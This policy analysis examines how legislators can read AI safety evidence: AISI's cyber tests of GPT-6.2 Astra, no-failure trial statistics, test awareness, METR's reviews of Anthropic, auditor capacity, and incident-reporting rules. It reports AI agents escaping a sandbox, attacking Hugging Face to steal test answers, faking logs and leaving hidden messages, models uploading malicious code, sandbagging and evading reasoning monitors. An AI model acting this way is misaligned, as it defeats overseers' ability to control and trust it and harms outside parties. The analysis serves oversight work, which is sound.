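A model's failure against one target is also weak evidence that it will fail against another. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." AISI later found that the same model could break into a hardened network in every run it completed. The findings can both be right because the targets were different. But an aide who had read only Irregular's summary might have told a legislator that well-defended networks were still safe.

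Lawmakers can require testers to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would, though not to try everything. This is roughly the standard in the EU's code. Lawmakers can also require testers to report how hard they tried. A result without this information is hard to use, because "the model failed" could mean one attempt with no tools or a hundred attempts by experts.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

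AISI published its results for two OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The test network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

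GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in usage costs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer."

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) does not show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now hack a large company for $168, though a legislator could easily read it that way. The paper reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show what the model could do with the safeguards on, against an active security team, or without the head start.

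| Condition | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | What the model can do for someone who has its weights or gets past its protections | Whether a customer could get the same help from the public version |
| No active defenders | The model can find and follow a route through a hardened network | Whether a security team would notice and stop it |
| Extra access from a setup error | The model can complete an attack from that starting point | Whether it would have succeeded without the head start |
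| No planted weakness | The model can find flaws that nobody put there for it | How common such flaws are in real companies |

The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and finding vulnerabilities, but hardly better at avoiding detection, where it scored 52% compared with 51%.

A test run with safeguards off is still useful to legislators, even though it doesn't measure the public product. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its findings don't reflect performance with safeguards on. But legislators deciding how well developers must protect their weights need to know what a thief could do with the model without safeguards. To decide whether the public version is safe to sell, they need a test with safeguards on.

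The test also bears on OpenAI's own threshold for rating a model "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before the AISI test, OpenAI had said, based on its preliminary evaluations, that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both models.

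Because a test may be unable to rule out a capability, a law that attaches duties to one should state whether the developer must show that its model lacks it or a regulator must show that the model has it. Failed attempts to elicit a capability prove little, so the side with the burden of proof will often lose. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers to write their own thresholds, so they would decide who has the burden unless the Under Secretary's regulations did.

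### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a developer tells a committee that testers tried 300 times to get a model to give dangerous help, and it refused every time. This sounds close to perfect. But if the model actually fails once in every hundred attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

If a test of 300 trials finds no failures, the result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

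An aide can do this calculation in a meeting by dividing three by the number of clean trials.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same reasoning applies to an unbroken run of successes. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so AISI's few runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually beats this particular network.

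The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely true. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. Test cases also aren't a random sample of what customers type. Testers who write unusually hard attacks may find a higher failure rate than ordinary users would, and testers who stick to obvious questions will miss the strange requests that turn up among millions of real ones.

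Attackers can keep trying, which raises their chance of success. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, so 8.5% got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real figure may be quite different, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Legislators should still ask how often attackers succeed over repeated attempts, as well as on the first.

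The number of failures a society can accept depends on how much harm each one could do. A single working set of instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster, while even ten thousand rude answers a day would only be embarrassing. For the worst harms, no practical number of trials could show that a model's failure rate is low enough, so developers also need safeguards that still work when the model fails.

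### When a model recognizes a test

A propensity test, which measures how a model tends to behave, is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested because their training text includes research on AI testing and test scenarios often look artificial. When this happens, their written reasoning may mention the test. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass and then behave differently in real use.

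OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two findings are worse together than either is alone, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether it has detected a test.

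Experts can disagree about the cause of the same improvement. Anthropic and AISI both found that some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains it. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from training, but it may not if it comes from awareness of being tested.

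When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. A success on a capability test still counts, because a model can't fake breaking into a hardened network. A failure is less certain, because the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behavior on a propensity test is the least certain result. Bad behavior can also mislead, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may act more recklessly than it would if its surroundings seemed real.

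Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. An official who reads "the model showed no deceptive behavior" in a developer's filing should therefore ask how the testers checked whether the model recognized the test, and what they found when they made the scenarios more realistic.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

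Anthropic's report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, was low as of July 2026. It uses all three kinds of evidence to argue that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

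In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

That makes their agreement much less reassuring than it sounds. Reassurance that depends on models having weak capabilities no longer holds once they improve, and AISI's results show how quickly that can happen. In April a model had just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by November two models could beat its hardest one. A law that treated METR's agreement as lasting approval would be relying on what was true of particular models in July.

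METR concluded that the risk was "low", but it couldn't establish that the models were well aligned. Its reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. An official who recorded only the conclusion would miss these limits, which are the most useful part of the review.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

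Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Evaluators with better access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR saw extensive internal data for a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

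METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. An auditor can accept a company's conclusion and still reject its argument, so a pass/fail form would be a poor way to collect an auditor's findings.

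The FRONTIER Act would fix part of this by giving IVOs and federal officials access to unredacted material and requiring each IVO to describe any limits on what it could see. But a developer could still remove information about its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public version. That probably covers the sort of monitoring examples that changed METR's mind, so outside researchers and most legislators would not see them.

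### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would require more of an IVO than METR attempted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the benchmark for an IVO's assessments as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

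On the risk side, tests can show whether a model gives more help with weapons than public sources do, how often its safeguards fail under attack, and how often it tries to get around monitoring. They can't show how many people will attempt an attack or how far the damage would spread, so auditors would have to get those estimates from intelligence agencies, epidemiologists and other specialists. The benefits also have to be forecast, but the bill's list of what an assessment report must contain doesn't include an estimate of them.

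Comparing a model's risks with its benefits is a value judgment. Someone has to decide how much medical progress or economic growth would justify a given chance of mass death, and whether benefits to a company's customers can offset risks to people who never use its products. An engineer has no special authority on either question.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these choices. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion and the worst realistic accident would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $130 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm if the chance of the accident is below about 38%. Read this way, the standard would let a company release a model with a one-in-three chance of killing 10,000 people, which hardly any legislator would accept.

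If the worst case is 100 million deaths instead, the same $50 billion justifies a risk of only about one in 26,000. No existing test can distinguish that risk from one in a thousand. The auditor's answer would therefore depend mainly on which catastrophe the auditor assumed, and two competent IVOs with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions.

The standard has a sensible purpose. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, and any other limit involves some judgment about what the benefits are worth. The US Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves medicines. But it can draw on clinical trials, and the patients who take the risk are usually the ones who stand to benefit, whereas the victims of an attack on a power grid may never have used the model that aided it.

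Another weakness is that the bill compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. A very useful model could meet the standard with poor safeguards, even if better ones were cheap. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress could add a similar duty and keep the comparison.

Congress could also take the value judgments away from the auditors. Legislators, or an official answerable to them, would set the highest acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe, and the IVO would estimate whether a developer's risk was within that limit. Even without an amendment, the Under Secretary, who can set minimum requirements for assessments, could require IVOs to list their assumptions about benefits separately from their technical findings. A legislator could then disagree with the assumptions without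 disputing the tests.

### Whether enough competent auditors exist

The main argument for independent audits is that developers have a financial interest in finding their own models safe, and few outsiders have the access needed to check. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that policymakers see independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review, which would also require the government to have its own testers. METR's reviews support the case for access, since seeing withheld material changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

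Regular audits can also follow a company over time. METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than testing one model when it goes on sale. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. It requires the IVO to report at least every six months and to cover models that the company uses only internally. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days.

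Some critics doubt that AI auditors have clear enough claims or methods to work with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI auditors would therefore have to invent many of their rules while applying them, unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against accepted rules.

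Others doubt the auditors. Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR acknowledges the ties, and it shares a research center with some employees of AI developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also admits that in a voluntary assessment of several companies, it offered them a way to withdraw quietly and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

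Gyges is right that METR can't make a company change anything, but goes too far in dismissing it altogether. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" even though the company held a veto over publication, so it is able to criticize Anthropic, and it can inform the public and other researchers. A law could supply the authority to require changes through licenses, compulsory access and fines, all of which are in the FRONTIER Act.

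A law can't supply experienced people as easily. METR's team with near-employee access to Anthropic has six members, according to Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report. Probably about half a dozen companies are large enough to need an IVO under the bill, so teams of that size would need around 36 specialists, not counting those needed for the yearly compliance audits of smaller developers. The bill would also require an IVO to prove its independence from the industry, and a stricter test would exclude more qualified applicants, because many people with the right skills work for the developers or used to.

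To attract auditors, the bill makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for willful misconduct. Without this immunity, a single disaster could bankrupt an auditor, and few firms might enter the business. But the immunity also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the license if a model the IVO has verified turns out not to meet the standard. An IVO can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a good reason to report its doubts. Because each developer hires its own IVO, a company could still look for the most lenient licensed one.

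The bill's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage. An IVO could hire specialists as subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs to meet demand. Developers would not have to undergo an outside assessment until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room to take on a client. If no applicant qualified for a license, even the largest developers would never have to undergo one.

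## Incident reporting: deciding which events count

An independent verification organization under the FRONTIER Act would report every six months, and only on the largest developers. If a model breaks into another company's computers between two reports, the government will learn of it quickly only if the developer must report it or chooses to. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law was the only American one in force. A state official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

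### The reportable events and their deadlines

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
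- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

As in the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of the listed ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

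New York's final law has the same four events, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became SB 315, repeats them almost word for word. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would make one large change by counting unauthorized access to weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

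The EU AI Act defines serious incidents by their results. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for developers that sign it and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights.

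| Rule | Access to weights | Loss of control | Deceiving the developer | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes, if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |
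| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, but undefined | As in California | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious breaches | Only through its results | Only through its results | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

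All four American texts also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These reports go to the police or another suitable authority.

The words "single incident" narrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the earlier discussion draft left them out. The bill puts them back, so a model that helped with thirty separate attacks, each killing two people, would not have caused a catastrophe under the bill's definition.

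SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but if one fails to report, the Attorney General can seek a fine only if it is a large developer, with revenue over $500 million. IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, describes the same limit in New York. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines against any frontier developer.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident". It covers any foundation model and includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't affect what a company must report. An aide who used it to explain the reporting rules would wrongly tell a legislator that companies must report such thefts to the state.

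### When a developer has "discovered" an incident

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A California State Assembly committee analysis for members described it as starting when the incident occurs. Under that rule, a developer could miss the deadline before it knew that anything had happened.

The Hugging Face breach shows how far apart the possible starting dates can be. Mission Local reported that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI's 15 days to report would have started shortly before 21 July if discovery means knowing that its own agents were responsible, but could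 have started weeks earlier if detecting unexplained activity is enough.

Governor Hochul's memorandum of December 2025, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer reached "the determination" that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed its report by investigating slowly. The final law also starts the period when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay the start by declining to draw a conclusion.

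But New York's text joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one applies, so a developer could argue for the later one. The sponsor's statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supports the stricter reading, saying that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois avoided the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

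The FRONTIER Act uses reasonable belief as the starting point for its ordinary 72-hour report, but the time for the urgent 24-hour report starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. The most dangerous events would therefore have the vaguer starting point. This is probably an oversight, since all three state laws have the same wording in their 24-hour clauses and the drafters may have copied it.

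Three days is too short to find out exactly what happened in a complicated breach. The laws allow for this by initially requiring only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use. Developers can amend the report later.

### Access to weights and internal use

Because of the injury condition in the state laws, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model, the developer would have no duty to tell any of the three states unless somebody was hurt. The injury might come years later, when a report would be of little use, in an attack that nobody could trace to the stolen model.

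The FRONTIER Act would require a report as soon as the developer had good reason to believe the theft had happened. Its wording may be a little too broad, because an engineer who opens a file of weights without the right permission has arguably gained "unauthorized access". Drafters could exclude minor lapses by staff who never copied or changed anything. A customer who misuses a model through a chat window does not gain access to the weights, which stay on the developer's computers.

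The American definitions cover models before release because they depend on how much compute went into training. A developer's own agents therefore count as much as a product on sale. This leaves a small gap, since a model partway through training isn't a frontier model until it passes 10^26 operations, even if staff are already testing it. The EU's duties mostly attach to models on the European market, so it is less clear whether an incident with an unreleased model counts.

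### Three meanings of "loss of control"

None of the American texts defines "loss of control", and people who work on AI risk use the phrase for events of very different severity.

In the weakest sense of "loss of control", a model does something outside the limits its developer set, such as a coding agent deleting a file it was instructed to leave alone. In a stronger sense, the model acts for some time where the developer can't see it or can't stop it. In the strongest sense, nobody can get control back. The International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned scientific review, uses the phrase in the strongest sense. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the weakest, since it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and a model that is easy to shut down can still fail to do what its developer directs.

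The ambiguity matters less in the state laws, because the developer has to report only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act removes that condition, so whether a developer has to report depends on how the phrase is interpreted. Developers would have to report every agent that doesn't follow instructions under the weakest meaning, but under the strongest the government would get the report too late for it to help.

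The bill's list of subjects for regulations doesn't include defining "loss of control." The Under Secretary could require more information in each report, but a developer's lawyers would have to decide within 72 hours whether a report was due. If they decided it wasn't and a court later disagreed, the developer could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading control", which suggests that the model itself has to act. If a power cut disables a developer's monitoring system, the developer has in one sense lost control of its agents, even though they did nothing to evade it.

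### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident as it was known in July. OpenAI was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Staff had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

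Nobody is known to have gained access to OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt. The financial damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining grounds for reporting are loss of control and deception.

The incident doesn't qualify as a reportable loss of control under the state laws, because there was no injury. It probably would under the FRONTIER Act, because the agents left the sandbox against OpenAI's wishes and attacked an outside company before OpenAI had worked out what was happening. A lawyer could still argue that control was never really lost, since Hugging Face ended the intrusion and OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time.

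The deception clause requires a developer to report an event only if it meets several conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was far from clear that this event met them all, because public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that did much to settle the question. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deception under almost any definition, and the log is part of the developer's monitoring.

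The exception for tests doesn't seem to apply either. Evaluators often tempt a model to deceive them, and without the exception each success would be a reportable incident. But the exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local makes the exception much too wide by describing SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". An official who read the law that way would exclude nearly everything that goes wrong before a model's release.

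Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited damage and was far from causing mass injury. Their reading is fair, but the clause concerns what an event demonstrates about a model rather than how much damage it did. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack among the routes to catastrophe, and in this breach hundreds of agents carried one out using a previously unknown flaw. "Increased" is still hard to apply because the law doesn't supply a baseline, so OpenAI could say that it already knew its models were this good at hacking.

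Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view at a legislative hearing on 10 August, weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings. His conclusion was defensible given what the public knew then, but it is much harder to defend now.

In the EU, the breach probably falls under the five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. It is less clear whether it was a serious incident under the AI Act itself, which would require something like serious harm to property. The breach also happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models.

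### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. These four incidents do not include the separate UK test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope.

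It isn't clear whether SB 53 applied to Anthropic. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the law's compute threshold by late January. Anthropic's newer models have very probably passed it too, but outsiders can't check because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute.

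Even if the law did apply, Anthropic had nothing to report. The incidents involved no stolen weights or injuries, and without concealment, they did not meet the deception clause's first condition. The malicious package might have deceived whoever downloaded it, but the clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer". The state laws therefore don't cover a model's open attack on strangers, but may cover the same attack if the model hides it from its developer.

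Whether this incident counts under the FRONTIER Act depends entirely on whether it was a loss of control. Testers told the models to attack a pretend company, but a human mistake put real companies within reach, and the models attacked a real one. One reading is that the testers lost control of the network, while the models did roughly what they were asked. But a developer has not reliably directed a model that attacks a real company when told to attack a pretend one. The models also had evidence that something was wrong and carried on. The phrase "loss of control" supports both readings, and there is a good case for reporting the incident either way.

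| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Arguable, through the deception clause | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably, through deception or loss of control | Only under a broad meaning of loss of control |
| EU AI Act's own definition | Doubtful without serious harm | Doubtful without serious harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a cyberattack | Probably, if the intrusions were serious enough |

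New York and Illinois could not have received a report in any case, because their laws were not yet in effect.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May. That incident did not become public until September.

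### What the authorities have published

California has published almost nothing about the incident reports it receives. The state's Office of Emergency Services tells developers how to submit them confidentially on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law requires the office to publish an annual summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. As of August, the register listed no summary as filed.

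Legislators don't know either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." An absence of reports could mean that no incident qualified, that companies judged their own incidents too leniently, or that the office has reports it can't discuss. There is also no public indication of whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported its incidents to the European Commission, which has its own confidentiality rules.

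The annual summaries may not help much, because they can contain only anonymized and aggregated information and there are very few frontier developers. If the office received a single report in a year, readers could easily guess which company sent it, so the office might leave out nearly everything of interest. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from the two companies and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company responded. A report under SB 53 would not have been a substitute because, according to Arnold and Llerena, it wouldn't have had to include details such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents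 had, how long the breach went unnoticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Three of the four events in the state laws require harm, so the laws exclude most near misses.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act included them. It covered any incident that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted by the law firm Willkie (2025). This would probably have covered the breach of Hugging Face and quite possibly Anthropic's incidents. The test was removed by the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar test, and listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as one way to meet it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the OpenAI incident,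 and the wording supports him.

The best-known lesson about ignoring near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

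The US government responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

AI developers were in a similar position in 2026, when several of them ran hacking tests in environments that were less isolated than they believed. A quick, confidential notice about the first breakout could have led the others to check their own test networks.

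Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wants a stronger version of the law, which it once opposed.

### The case against broad definitions

Broad definitions could produce so many reports that the few serious ones would be hard to find, particularly for a state office without AI specialists. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and step outside their permissions in one task out of every ten thousand. Under the weakest meaning of loss of control, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day. California's emergency services office made a similar argument to Mission Local, saying that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity problems at AI companies.

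Short deadlines and heavy fines encourage companies to report anything doubtful, as happened with data breaches. In 2018 the EU began requiring companies to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. A few months later, Britain's data protection regulator said its helpline was getting about 500 calls a week from organizations about breaches, roughly a third of them about events that didn't need reporting. Taking calls helped, because staff could turn away minor cases before anyone wrote a report.

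Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. He then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November and, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

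Another developer might conclude from this that it is better to keep quiet, though silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report would reduce that disadvantage because every company would have to disclose.

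Legislators can reduce the legal risk further by limiting how officials use reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the Attorney General from relying on one in court. Illinois requires developers to send their reports directly to both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). By contrast, Congress's 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure largely bars regulators from basing enforcement on information they got only from a company's report. A similar rule for AI would make it safer for developers to report incidents candidly, and prosecutors could still bring a case with evidence they found elsewhere.

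Incident reports can also reveal security flaws. A full account of the Hugging Face breach would have had to describe the flaw that let the agents out, and anyone who read the account before the software's makers had fixed the flaw could have used it too. That is a good reason to keep reports confidential and to send a brief notice first and the technical details later, but a weak reason not to tell the government at all.

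The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rules may discourage developers from monitoring their agents. A developer has to report only what it learns, so the one that monitors most closely will have the most to report. If legislators treat a high number of reports as a sign of a dangerous company, developers will have a reason to look less carefully. NASA warns users of its aviation database that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common the problem is. Legislators who read the first summaries of AI incidents will need the same warning. They could also require a minimum standard of monitoring so that developers don't benefit from missing incidents.

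### A trigger that doesn't depend on intentions

Arnold and Llerena would still require a report when an event involves deception or loss of control, but they would also require reports of some events that involve neither. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or that show a security failure. They would let most of these reports come in slowly or in periodic batches and keep the short deadlines for emergencies.

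Their categories are sensible but still need judgment, since almost anything a new model does may be unexpected to someone. For breakouts, drafters could use a plainer test that requires a developer to report if a model that it or its testers were running entered someone else's computer system without permission. An engineer can answer that from server records, without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone or whether control was lost.

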